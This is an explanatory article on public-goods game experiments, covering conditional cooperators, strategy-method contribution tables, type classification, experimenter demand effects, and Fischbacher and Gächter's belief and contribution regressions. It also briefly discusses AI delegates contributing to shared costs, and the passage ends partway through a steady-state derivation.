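# Conditional cooperators and the decline of contributions in public-goods experiments

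## The public-goods game and the fall in contributions

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put in a common project, whose return all members share equally whether they contributed or not. Economists and psychologists use this experiment to study how people come to provide goods such as clean air, public health and national defence, which benefit even those who never paid for them. They have run it hundreds of times since the 1970s. Participants usually begin by contributing about half of their money, then contribute less over repeated rounds. A simple theory of self-interest predicts neither the generous start nor the slow fall, and researchers still disagree about the cause of the fall.

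### The standard game

In the standard design four people each receive 20 tokens, which the experimenter exchanges for real money at the end. All four decide at the same time, without talking, how many tokens to put in the project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so every token in the project pays 0.4 of a token to each member, no matter who put it there. A participant's payoff for the round is therefore:

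payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

Gächter and colleagues used these numbers in a laboratory experiment, and *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* reanalyses the data. The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, which is what each member gets back when anyone puts one token in the project. Ledyard's survey of the early experiments, *Public Goods* (1993), traces the term to Isaac, Walker and Thomas, who began to vary this number systematically in 1984. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) gives the two conditions that make such a game a dilemma. The marginal per capita return must be below 1 (here it is 0.4), so that contributing leaves the contributor worse off, and the return multiplied by the number of members must be above 1 (here it is 1.6), so that the group benefits.

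If nobody contributes, each member ends with 20 tokens. If everybody contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each member receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one member keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything, the project holds 60 and pays each member 24. The three contributors end with 24, and the fourth ends with 44, which is the same 24 plus the 20 tokens they kept. The contributors still do better than if nobody had contributed. But if only two members contribute everything and the other two contribute nothing, the project pays each member 16, so the two contributors each end with 4 tokens fewer than if nobody had contributed.

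The table gives one participant's payoff for a few combinations.

| Own contribution | Others contribute 0 on average | Others contribute 10 on average | Others contribute 20 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

### Why a money-maximiser contributes nothing

In every column of the table, the payoff drops by 6 for each 10 tokens contributed. A token the participant keeps is worth 1, while a token contributed to the project returns 0.4 to that participant, a loss of 0.6. The others' contributions add to the payoff but do not change that loss. Someone who cares only about the money should therefore contribute nothing, even when certain that the other three will contribute everything. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

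In a single round, the same choice earns a participant the most, whatever she expects the others to contribute. So a participant who contributes more because she expects the others to contribute more either wants something besides her own earnings or has misread the payoffs.

Repetition complicates the argument, because a contribution in round 1 may influence what the others do in round 2. One extra token costs its contributor 0.6. If each of the three others responded by contributing one more token, the first contributor would earn 1.2 from those tokens. A selfish participant might therefore contribute early on as an investment.

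When everyone knows how many rounds there will be, backward induction rules out that possibility. In the tenth and last round, contributing nothing is the best choice because there are no later rounds to influence. All the players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 9 can change what happens in round 10, and contributing nothing is best in round 9 too. The same reasoning extends back to round 1. Contributing nothing in every round is therefore the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, as *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) notes. This means it is the only set of plans in which each player's plan is the best reply to the others' at every point the game could reach.

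The reasoning depends on every player being selfish and rational, and being sure that all the others are too. Ledyard points to models, by Kreps and colleagues among others, in which selfish participants contribute in the early rounds and stop towards the end if there is even a small chance that some participants are not fully rational.

### What participants do

Ledyard describes a simple version of the game. Four undergraduates each get $5 and put any part of it in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them. The group typically contributes $8 to $12 of its $20, or 40 to 60 per cent. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, later pooled 237 repeated games with 17,940 participants, from studies up to 2017, and found an average first-round contribution of 49 per cent. In the standard game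 that is just under 10 of the 20 tokens. People who know they will play only once contribute similar amounts. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, report averages of 40 to 50 per cent in groups of four, and doubling the marginal per capita return from 0.4 to 0.8 did not detectably raise them.

For the last round, Ledyard tabulates three early experiments that repeated the game.

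| Experiment | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac, McCue and Plott | 50% | 9% |
| Kim and Walker | 68% | 8% |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas | 51% | 19% |

Participants in the Isaac, McCue and Plott experiment and in Kim and Walker's did not know how many rounds they would play, so backward induction had no known last round to start from. Contributions still fell below 10 per cent. The three rows are otherwise hard to compare because group sizes and payoffs differed considerably between the experiments, and Kim and Walker also deceived participants about group size. The rows are better read as a range than as an estimate.

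Across the 237 games of Burton-Chellew and West, contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points per round (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 2.6). At that rate, a game that began at 49 per cent would still be at about 27 per cent in round ten, well above the last rounds in Ledyard's table. The gap is probably due partly to the mix of games, which includes groups of up to 100 people and marginal per capita returns from 0.02 to 0.8. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and at lower returns, so they should fall relatively fast in a game with four people and a return of 0.4.

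Many meta-analyses (statistical studies that pool the results of earlier experiments) report only the average over a whole session, which combines high early contributions with low later ones. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups, and *Aging and wisdom*, a later review, gives her overall average as 37.7 per cent of the tokens. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, found an average of 40 per cent across 71 studies in which people played every round with the same group. Both figures fit the round-by-round data, since contributions that start at 49 per cent and fall by 2.4 points a round average 38 per cent over ten rounds. Contributions in individual treatments ranged from 11 to 74 per cent in Fiala and Suetens's data. Zelmer found that a higher marginal per capita return and a chance to communicate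 raised contributions, and that experienced participants contributed less than newcomers.

Contributions declined over the rounds in almost every population in a 15-country comparison reproduced in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), although the level of contributions varied a lot from place to place. Suchon and Théroude list the decline among the field's established patterns in their 2025 meta-analysis of 24 experiments where some members start with more tokens than others. They add that this inequality lowers contributions further, mainly because richer members contribute a smaller share of what they have.

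Contributions do not fall in every design. Isaac, Walker and Thomas found that repetition lowered contributions at a return of 0.3 but had no clear effect at 0.75, and Isaac, Walker and Williams found no effect of repetition in groups of 40 and 100 people, according to Ledyard. Contributions can also hold steady in very small groups. In the two-person games of *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, pairs contributed roughly 55 to 70 per cent, and the level stayed stable or rose.

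A falling average also doesn't show whether everyone is contributing slightly less or some people are giving up while others carry on, and survey figures are mostly averages of this kind. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) covers ten rounds in 134 Honduran villages, where the mean contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, out of a possible 12. After round 3, contributions visibly separated into a low cluster and a high one. Over the session, the number of people contributing nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number contributing everything barely changed.

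### Fixed groups and random regrouping

If people contribute early to encourage the others, that motive should disappear once they stop meeting the same people. Experimenters therefore compare fixed groups, which stay together for all rounds, with random regrouping, in which a computer reshuffles the participants in the room into new groups after every round. Regrouped participants gain experience of the game but have little chance to build a reputation.

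Andreoni introduced the comparison between fixed groups and random regrouping in 1988. Thirty people played in fixed groups and forty were randomly regrouped. They played ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens per person and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Ledyard reprints the average contributions, shown below as percentages of the 50 tokens.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
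|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 48 | 46 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 26 | 22 | 27 | 12 |
| Random regrouping | 51 | 53 | 49 | 44 | 46 | 44 | 36 | 39 | 28 | 24 |

Contributions fell both in fixed groups and among regrouped participants, and the fixed groups contributed less throughout, although they had more reason to build goodwill. This was surprising, and many researchers repeated the comparison. In *Partners versus Strangers*, Andreoni and Croson (2008) counted thirteen such comparisons: fixed groups contributed more in five, regrouped participants contributed more in four, and four showed no difference. Contributions were higher in fixed groups in Croson's own experiment, a close replication with groups of four, and in Zelmer's pooled estimate. Fixed groups may well contribute modestly more on average, but the evidence is mixed, and a motive that works only in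 fixed groups cannot explain a decline that also occurs among regrouped participants.

Ledyard cautions that whatever remains is not necessarily learning. Regrouped participants face different people every round, which makes their results noisier and might slow their learning, so the comparison does not cleanly separate strategy from experience.

### Two families of explanation

One explanation for the decline is that many participants are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) argue that contributions fall because these people, on average, contribute somewhat less than the others do. Chaudhuri surveys the work behind this view in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*. Burton-Chellew and West instead argue that participants are confused learners,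 who contribute at first because they misunderstand the game and contribute less as they learn the payoffs. However, contributions tend to jump back up when an experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game. Both explanations predict that contributions start at an intermediate level and then fall, so we cannot tell them apart from the average decline alone.

Why contributions fall now also matters in practice for AI delegates, which are AI systems that make decisions on behalf of a person, the principal. A delegate that decides how much of its principal's budget to put towards a shared cost is playing something close to a public-goods game, and the principal may well want it to reciprocate, contributing only if the others do. The designer can give the delegate the payoff formula, which should remove much of the confusion. But if human contributions fall because people match one another imperfectly,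 then contributions could also fall among delegates that copy human matching, even if every delegate understands the game.

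## Strategy-method experiments: who contributes if others do

Conditional cooperation concerns how much a person would contribute if the others contributed a certain amount, which an ordinary round of the game doesn't reveal. A participant who contributes 5 tokens may have expected 5 from the others and matched them, or expected 15 and fallen short. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred conditional cooperation from patterns in the data of ordinary games. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, measured it directly with the strategy method, which Selten had devised in 1967 for an experiment on competition among a few firms. Participants state in advance what they would do in each possible situation, and the experimenter carries out one of the answers for real money.

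### The contribution table

The participants played the standard game once, and the session ran as follows.

1. Participants read the instructions and answered ten control questions about the payoffs. All of them solved all ten.
2. Each participant chose an unconditional contribution, as in the ordinary game.
3. Each participant filled in a contribution table. It had 21 rows, one for every average that the other three might contribute, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 20. In each row the participant entered what she would contribute in that case.
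4. One participant threw a four-sided die, and the number that came up picked one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table. The other three made their unconditional contributions.

Fischbacher and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a group whose unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. If the die selects the fourth member, the other three contribute 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6. She entered 5 in the row for 6, so she contributes 5 instead of her unconditional 10. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays each member 9.2. With the 15 tokens she kept, she ends with 24.2.

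If she had entered 0 in that row, the project would have held 18 tokens and she would have ended with 27.2. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, earning her the most in every row, so a selfish participant who understands the payoffs should enter 21 zeros. She doesn't need to guess whether the others are selfish or rational, since each row fixes what they contribute.

The unconditional contribution is a slightly less clean measure of selfishness. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish participant might make an unconditional contribution if she thinks the member with the table is a conditional cooperator. At these payoffs she would lose by doing so. One extra token raises the average of the three unconditional contributions by a third of a token. Even if rounding turned that third into a whole token and the fourth member matched it, she would get back 0.4 for the 0.6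 she gave up.

Any row of the table can determine real payments, so participants have a reason to take every row seriously. Because they play only once, they can't build a reputation by raising an entry. Each row states what the others contribute, so a participant's beliefs about them don't affect her entries. If her entries rise with the others' contributions, she either wants to reciprocate or has misread the payoffs. The control questions make misreading less likely but don't rule it out.

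### What the Zurich students entered

The 44 participants were first- and second-semester students at the University of Zurich, in various fields other than economics. They earned 27.6 Swiss francs on average, about $21 at the time. Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the participants' tables into four groups.

| Type | Participants | Entries in the table | Average unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
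| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Rise with the others' average | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | 0 in every row | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Rise until the others give about 10, then fall | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 (7%) | 1 token in every row (one person); no clear pattern (two people) | 12.7 |

Among the conditional cooperators, 16 never lowered their entry from one row to the next, but only 4 of them matched perfectly, entering exactly the others' average in all 21 rows. Five more sometimes lowered an entry, although their tables clearly rose overall. (These published counts add up to 21, one short of the 22.) Only 11.9 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries lay above perfect matching. People who aimed at perfect matching and made careless mistakes would overshoot about as often as they undershot, but these participants mostly undershot, which cost them less.

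People who enter zero in every row should also contribute nothing unconditionally, yet the 13 free riders contributed 2.0 tokens on average. The standard deviation was 5.3, so a few of them probably contributed a lot while most contributed nothing. Those few may have been betting on a generous fourth member, or they may not have thought the game through.

In a questionnaire after the experiment, Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in the table again hypothetically. The answers were almost identical, so the students evidently meant what they had entered, at least over an hour or so. The small sample is a bigger weakness. With 44 people, a measured share of 50 per cent is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent.

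### How far people fall short

Fischbacher and colleagues described the typical pattern as conditional cooperation with a "self-serving bias". In the public-goods literature, this means that people contribute more when others contribute more, but still less than the others do. Psychologists use the same term for the habit of taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures, but here it doesn't imply that people deceive themselves.

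Neugebauer, Perote, Schmidt and Loos called the same pattern "selfish-biased conditional cooperation" in the title of a 2009 paper, and other researchers call it "imperfect conditional cooperation". In *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), Andreozzi and colleagues apply the second term to every conditional cooperator who doesn't match the others' contributions exactly, which would include somebody who always gives more than the others. Here, imperfect matching means giving less than the others.

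*Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* reports a later, larger experiment in which 282 people filled in the 21-row table. Of these, 123 (43.6 per cent) were conditional cooperators and 70 (24.8 per cent) were free riders. The results show the size of the shortfall in each row. The first line below gives the average entry of all 282 people. The second is calculated from the first and leaves out the free riders, whose entries are all zero.

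| Others contribute on average | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entry, everyone | 1.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Average entry, without the free riders | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 13.3 |

So free riders account for only part of the gap. The other 212 people nearly match their group members when those members contribute 5 tokens, but contribute about two thirds as much when they contribute everything. The gap widens as group members contribute more. Some of that widening must come from hump-shaped tables, which pull down the average in the upper rows, so the second line doesn't quite show how the typical conditional cooperator behaves.

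### Sorting the tables into types

The share of conditional cooperators depends on how they are defined. Fischbacher and colleagues used a rank correlation, which measures whether a participant's table entries tend to rise with the others' contributions. They classified a participant as a conditional cooperator if the correlation was positive and significant at the 1 per cent level. They classified participants who entered zero in every row as free riders, and identified hump-shaped tables by inspection.

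Later researchers applied these criteria somewhat differently. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled data on more than 7,000 people from 17 replications and refined the definitions to classify all the tables by one set of rules. They used a different correlation coefficient and added a fifth type, the unconditional cooperator, who enters the same positive amount in every row. The original findings largely held. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and unconditional cooperation was very rare. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, report that the share of conditional cooperators across the replications is usually around 50 per cent.

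A correlation shows whether a person contributes more when others do, but not how much more, which is a problem for explaining the decline. Someone who contributes 1 token for every 4 that the others contribute has the same perfect correlation as someone who matches them one for one. Contributions would presumably collapse in a group of the first kind but not in a group of the second, yet both groups consist entirely of conditional cooperators.

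*New Categories* makes this criticism at length and proposes calling people who never contribute more than the others "conditional free riders". Its data come from 265 people in Hungary, mostly university students, who answered an online questionnaire. Under the original rules, 80.4 per cent of them were conditional cooperators. Under the new rules, 42.6 per cent matched the others' contributions exactly, 16.6 per cent always contributed at least as much as the others, 13.6 per cent were conditional free riders, and 6.4 per cent contributed more than the others in some rows and less in other rows.

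The perfect matchers are a far larger group than in Zurich, where they were 4 of 44, most likely because the Hungarian respondents were not paid, so matching a generous group cost them nothing. The survey's classification is therefore more useful than its percentages.

Studies may also report different shares of free riders simply because they define them differently. Fischbacher and colleagues counted subjects as free riders only if they entered zero in all 21 rows of the contribution table. Other researchers include subjects who contribute up to about one token in each row, who contribute up to 10 or 20 per cent of the endowment on average, or who never contribute more than 25 per cent.

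Another approach, cluster analysis, derives the groups from the data. A computer measures how much each pair of tables differs, entry by entry, and groups similar tables together. The researcher chooses the number of groups and names them afterwards. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, sorted the tables of 232 American online workers both by Thöni and Volk's rules and by clustering, so the two methods can be compared on the same people.

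| Thöni and Volk's rules | Share | Clustering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 79.3% | Strong conditional cooperators (match about one for one) | 40.1% |
| | | Weak conditional cooperators (rise by less than one for one) | 38.8% |
| Free riders | 13.8% | Own maximisers (contribute little or nothing) | 18.5% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 3.0% | Unconditional high contributors | 2.6% |
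| Hump-shaped and other | 3.9% | | |

Clustering gives almost the same totals for conditional cooperators but splits them into two nearly equal groups, strong and weak. The strong group is sometimes smaller. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, put about a quarter of their participants in it. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* used another statistical model to divide 372 people into 171 cooperators, 107 "tempted cooperators" and 94 selfish players. The split between strong and weak matchers is more useful for explaining the decline than the overall share of conditional cooperators, because weak matchers pull a group's contributions down.

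### Other populations and other group sizes

Much of the follow-up work has tested whether people other than Zurich students fill in the table in the same way. Among 160 students at four universities in urban and rural Russia, the share of conditional cooperators was comparable to the Swiss one, and the four places differed little from each other. The remaining Russian participants, however, were distributed differently across the other types than the Swiss.

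*Who Cooperates* (2017) provides the best evidence on whole populations. It reports surveys of 8,500 people, representative of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost 50 per cent had conditionally cooperative contribution schedules. These people were on average richer, younger and more educated than the rest, so student samples may somewhat overrepresent them.

The same surveys included an experiment that did not rely on contribution schedules. The researchers gave respondents different expectations about how much others would cooperate, and those with higher expectations contributed significantly more. Because the researchers varied the expectations themselves, this is evidence that expectations affect contributions. A correlation between the two could arise just because people who plan to contribute assume that others are like them.

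The share of conditional cooperators varies a good deal across American samples. Eichenseer and Moser found 79.3 per cent, close to the 80.6 per cent that Kocher and colleagues had found in an earlier American sample, and both are far above the usual half. The four-country surveys also covered the United States, so these two figures are not enough to conclude that Americans are unusually likely to be conditional cooperators. The studies differ in recruitment, question format and classification rules, any of which could change the share.

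Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, avoid the classification problem by not sorting people into types. Their data come from the OECD's Trustlab project, which recruited 7,236 adults in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person had 10 units of money and filled in an 11-row table for a group of four, with the usual return of 0.4. The researchers fitted a straight line through each person's entries and used its slope to measure conditional cooperation. A slope of 1 means that the person adds a full unit for each unit the others add. The slope is 0 both for someone who gives nothing in every row and for someone who gives everything in every row, so the measure can't distinguish free riders from unconditional full contributors.

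The same people also played a trust game, in which one person sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. People with steeper slopes tended to return more, especially when they had received only a small amount. This suggests that the table captures something people carry from one situation to another, but the connection was modest. The strongest predictor of how much people returned was how much they gave in a game with no reciprocity, where one player divides money with a stranger. It explained about 10 per cent of the differences.

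Group size seems to have little effect on the mix of contributor types. Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had the same participants fill in tables for groups of different sizes, and the share of conditional cooperators stayed the same. The participants' choices also implied that conditional cooperators correctly expected others to be more cooperative in the larger group. Larger groups could therefore start at higher contributions even though their members respond to one another in the same way as members of smaller groups do.

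### Whether people keep their type

If conditional cooperation is a stable disposition, the contribution table a person fills in today should predict what they do next month or in a different game. The evidence over time is mixed. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) reviews four studies that measured the same people repeatedly.

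| Study | Game and timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volk and colleagues (2012) | Public-goods game, three times in five months | Half the participants had the same type all three times; 71% of these were conditional cooperators |
| Muller and colleagues (2008) | Public-goods game, five repetitions | 37% chose the same strategy every time |
| Brosig and colleagues (2007) | Two-person game, three times within three months | Conditional cooperation diminished |
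| Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) | Repeated measurement | Conditional cooperation diminished |

Half of Volk and colleagues' participants were the same type all three times, compared with about 16 per cent if types were assigned at random each time in the proportions found in Zurich. Muller and colleagues' participants were also fairly predictable. Of those who cooperated conditionally in any of the first four games, 69 per cent did so in the fifth.

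Still, only about 35 per cent of Volk and colleagues' participants were conditional cooperators on all three occasions. The findings of Brosig and colleagues and of Andreozzi and colleagues further complicate Fischbacher and colleagues' tentative explanation of the decline, which assumes that people's tables don't change with experience. If people also become less willing to match others' contributions with experience, contributions would fall faster than their first tables predict, and part of the fall would have a different cause.

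Stability across games looks better at first. Eichenseer and Moser's 232 participants filled in the contribution table and played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which the second player knows what the first has done. Each player either sends money or keeps it. If both send, each gets 20 points, and if both keep, each gets 10. If only one sends, the sender gets nothing and the other player gets 30. A conditional cooperator here is a second player who sends if the first sent and keeps if the first kept.

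Of the people who cooperated conditionally in this game, 93.3 per cent were also conditional cooperators according to the table, but so were 79.3 per cent of all participants. The two measures matched much less often for selfish players. Of the 78 people who kept the money whatever the first player did, only 27 were free riders in the table, and 44 were conditional cooperators.

The match was closer for free riders, as 84.4 per cent of those identified from the table were also selfish in the two-person game. So a table full of zeros is fairly good evidence of selfishness, whereas a rising table is weaker evidence of a wish to reciprocate. Almost 80 per cent of conditional cooperators who matched others' contributions strongly also cooperated conditionally in the two-person game, compared with 50 per cent of those who matched weakly. Eichenseer and Moser suspect that some participants who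 look cooperative in the table are selfish people who didn't fully understand the more complicated game. The experiments on confusion examine this possibility.

Gächter and colleagues had 138 American online participants play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in their payoffs, and gave them no results between games. Only 26 per cent used the same strategy as second player in all eight. Half of these were consistent free riders and the other half, 13 per cent of the whole sample, were consistent conditional cooperators. This is a strict test, because a single deviation in eight games is enough to fail it. But the changes in strategy were not random, since people reciprocated less when keeping the money paid more. A participant's type is probably best understood as her response at particular stakes, and the standard table records that response at only one return, 0.4.

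Ordinary personality questionnaires do not seem to identify conditional cooperators. In *The Importance of Reciprocity*, Bartosch and Mischkowski preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for two paid studies with 521 people in total. They expected conditional cooperation to be associated with Agreeableness, which in their questionnaire covers traits such as patience and forgiveness, but found no relationship. Conditional cooperation was also unrelated to Honesty-Humility, which covers fairness and modesty.

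### How the method affects the answers

A participant who must fill in 21 rows, each for a different contribution by the others, may well conclude that the experimenter expects 21 different answers. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect. Katuščák and Miklánek studied 259 students in Prague to measure how much of the apparent conditional cooperation comes from it.

They first made the game as simple as they could. Participants played in pairs, so each row referred to one person's contribution instead of an average of three. Each participant had 10 tokens. A token they kept was worth 20 Czech korunas, and a token they put in the project paid 15 korunas to each of the two, a marginal per capita return of 0.75. Participants had a printed table of both players' earnings for every combination of contributions, and the experimenters checked each person's quiz answers and explained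 any mistakes.

Half the participants then had to fill in 11 tickets, one for each amount the partner might contribute. The other half could do the same or choose one of two "exit options", which were to name a fixed contribution or to name a range from which a computer would draw the contribution at random. Katuščák and Miklánek also set up a placebo version of each condition, in which the number on the tickets was a random number from 0 to 10 instead of the partner's contribution, so participants had no reason to contribute more when it was high.

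| Type | Partner's contribution, no exit | Partner's contribution, with exit | Random number, no exit | Random number, with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 65.0% | 39.7% | 28.6% | 4.6% |
| Free riders | 20.0% | 36.5% | 24.3% | 36.4% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 1.7% | 19.0% | 11.4% | 53.0% |
| Hump-shaped | 8.3% | 1.6% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Other | 5.0% | 3.2% | 25.7% | 3.0% |

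Without the exit options, 28.6 per cent of participants "cooperated conditionally" with a random number, though only about 5 per cent would meet the definition if they filled in their tickets at random. With the exit options, the share in the placebo condition fell to 4.6 per cent, in line with random answers. The exit options also reduced the share of conditional cooperators in the real game from 65.0 to 39.7 per cent. Subtracting the original placebo share of 28.6 per cent from 65.0 per cent gives a similar estimate, 36.4 per cent.

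The 25-point fall in conditional cooperation was offset partly by more free riding and partly by more fixed positive contributions. The increase in fixed contributions matters for one of the literature's most consistent findings, that hardly anybody contributes unconditionally. In the usual design, a person who wants to contribute 5 tokens regardless of what others give has to write 5 in every row, and few do. When Katuščák and Miklánek let people state a fixed contribution once, 19 per cent were unconditional cooperators.

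Katuščák and Miklánek consider the objection that participants may choose the exit options because they are less work. One ticket is quicker to fill in than eleven, so a tired student might choose it despite caring what the partner does. They answer that participants have to sit through the session anyway, so the time saved is worth almost nothing to them. They add that a preference is hardly robust if people abandon it for a simpler option.

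I would not take that second answer quite as far as they do.

This answer works for classifying types in a laboratory. In a repeated game, however, participants see what the others contributed in the last round and can respond without writing out eleven answers, so people too lazy to fill in the tickets might still match the others' contributions. The true share of conditional cooperators in this game is probably between 40 and 65 per cent, and nearer 40. The 65 per cent may be above the usual half because the game was played in pairs with a high return. If the prompting effect is as large in groups of four, the usual half would fall to about 30 per cent, but that estimate is not reliable without a direct test.

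Another limit of the standard table, which Katuščák and Miklánek avoided by using pairs, is that it describes the others only by their average contribution. A participant may respond differently to three people who contribute 8 each than to one who contributes nothing and two who contribute 12, although the average is 8 in both cases. Some people may match the least generous member, and others may be impressed by the most generous. Because participants can enter only one response for each average, they have to guess how the others' contributions are distributed.

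Finally, a table is a plan made in advance. A person who calmly writes that she would contribute 8 if the others contributed 10 might feel differently when she learns that they really did. Economists call this the difference between "cold" and "hot" decisions. Gächter and colleagues, citing surveys by Brandts and Charness, report that earlier comparisons found no statistical differences between the strategy method and live responses. For public-goods games, the standard reference is *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia, 2012). *New Categories* cites it, along with Brandts and Charness, for the conclusion that the strategy method is a good estimator of what people do given their beliefs about the others. A table can therefore predict a live contribution only when combined with what the person expects the others to contribute,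 and in a repeated game that expectation changes from round to round.

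## Repeated games and simulations: how imperfect matching lowers contributions

To test whether imperfect matching lowers contributions over time, an experimenter has to know how each person responds to others' contributions and what that person expects others to contribute in each round. Fischbacher and Gächter measured both in the same people, then simulated the game to see whether the decline comes from how people respond or from how their expectations change.

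### Tables and live play in the same people

The participants were 140 students from the University of Zurich and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, none of them studying economics. In one part of the session they filled in the contribution table, using the same procedure as in 2001. In the other part they played ten rounds of the standard game with random regrouping. Each round they chose a contribution and stated a belief, and they earned a small bonus if the belief was accurate or nearly so. After each round they learned their group's total contribution.

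Three sessions began with the table and three with the ten rounds, and participants learned about the second part only after finishing the first. If playing the game changed what people were willing to contribute, the tables from the two kinds of session would differ. Fischbacher and Gächter found no detectable difference in the tables' slopes or average entries. Eighteen people who had already played the ten rounds entered zero throughout, compared with 14 of those who had not yet played, a difference well within chance.

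By the 2001 criteria, 55 per cent of subjects were conditional cooperators, 23 per cent were free riders, 12 per cent had hump-shaped tables and 10 per cent fitted no type. The mix was similar to that in the original experiment.

Contributions and beliefs fell in all six sessions. Contributions started at about 8 tokens, and a straight line fitted to all the data falls from 7.7 in round 1 to 2.0 in round 10. In almost every round the average contribution was lower than the average belief. The tables only partly predicted how each person would play. The correlation between the slope of a person's table and the slope of her live contributions against her beliefs was 0.39.

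### How beliefs change

Fischbacher and Gächter used regression, which finds the weights that best fit the data, to work out how people arrive at a belief:

belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' average contribution in the last round + 0.569 × own belief in the last round

If a participant expected 10 tokens and the others contributed only 6, her next belief is 0.118 + 2.49 + 5.69, or about 8.3. She moves roughly two fifths of the way from her old belief towards what she saw. The two weights add to 0.984, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1, so the new belief is essentially a weighted average of the old belief and the latest observation.

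Beliefs fell by about three quarters of a token per round, but the round number adds almost nothing once the equation includes the others' last contribution and the person's last belief. People seem to become more pessimistic because they see low contributions, not just because the game goes on. The weights on those two variables were also much the same in the first five rounds as in the last five.

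### What people contribute at a given belief

A contribution table and a belief together yield a prediction. If a participant believes that the others will contribute 10, and she wrote 5 in the row for 10, she should contribute 5. Fischbacher and Gächter compared these predictions with what people actually did:

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × table entry for the belief + 0.666 × belief

If people followed their tables exactly, the table entry would have a weight of 1 and the belief a weight of 0, and the reverse would hold if everyone matched perfectly. The estimates lie in between, so people contributed an amount between their table entry and perfect matching. The participant in the example would contribute −0.473 + 1.21 + 6.66, or about 7.4 tokens, which is 2.4 more than she wrote in her table but 2.6 less than she expects from the others. Since most table entries are below perfect matching,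 the weight on the belief makes people contribute more than their tables specify.

This extra generosity appears mainly in the early rounds. For a person with the average table, the equation gives a higher contribution than the table only when she expects more than about 3.5 tokens from the others. If she expects 2, the equation gives 1.3 tokens, while the average table entry is 1.8. Among the 90 per cent of participants who fitted one of the types, the weight on the table also rose from 0.385 in the first five rounds to 0.614 in the last five, and the weight on the belief fell from 0.582 to 0.376. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some people may have contributed extra early on to keep everyone's beliefs and contributions high, although they met new group members every round.

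The low weight on the table has other possible causes. Leaving out the people with unclassifiable tables raises it from 0.242 to 0.443, so noise from participants who may not have understood the task partly explains the low weight. Wolff (2018), in *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, observes that participants in experiments often fail to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs, and suggests that they may report their beliefs inaccurately or have unstable preferences. Either would weaken the link between table and contribution. The equation also accounts for only about a third of the variation in contributions, so it describes the average participant much better than any particular one.

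### The level at which a group settles

The link between a response rule and a decline is easiest to see in a group whose members all respond in the same way. The average table of the 140 participants is close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' contribution

Suppose also that beliefs are naive, so everybody expects the others to contribute what they did in the last round. A group that starts at 8 tokens then contributes 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4 in round 2, 2.8 in round 3 and 2.1 in round 4, and settles near 1.7. The calculations in this part are illustrations based on Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates and do not appear in their paper.

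The group stops changing when the rule returns the same number that went into it. Writing *a* for the intercept (what a person contributes if the others contribute nothing) and *b* for the slope, the steady level *c* satisfies *c* = *a* + *bc*, so

steady level = *a* / (1 − *b*)

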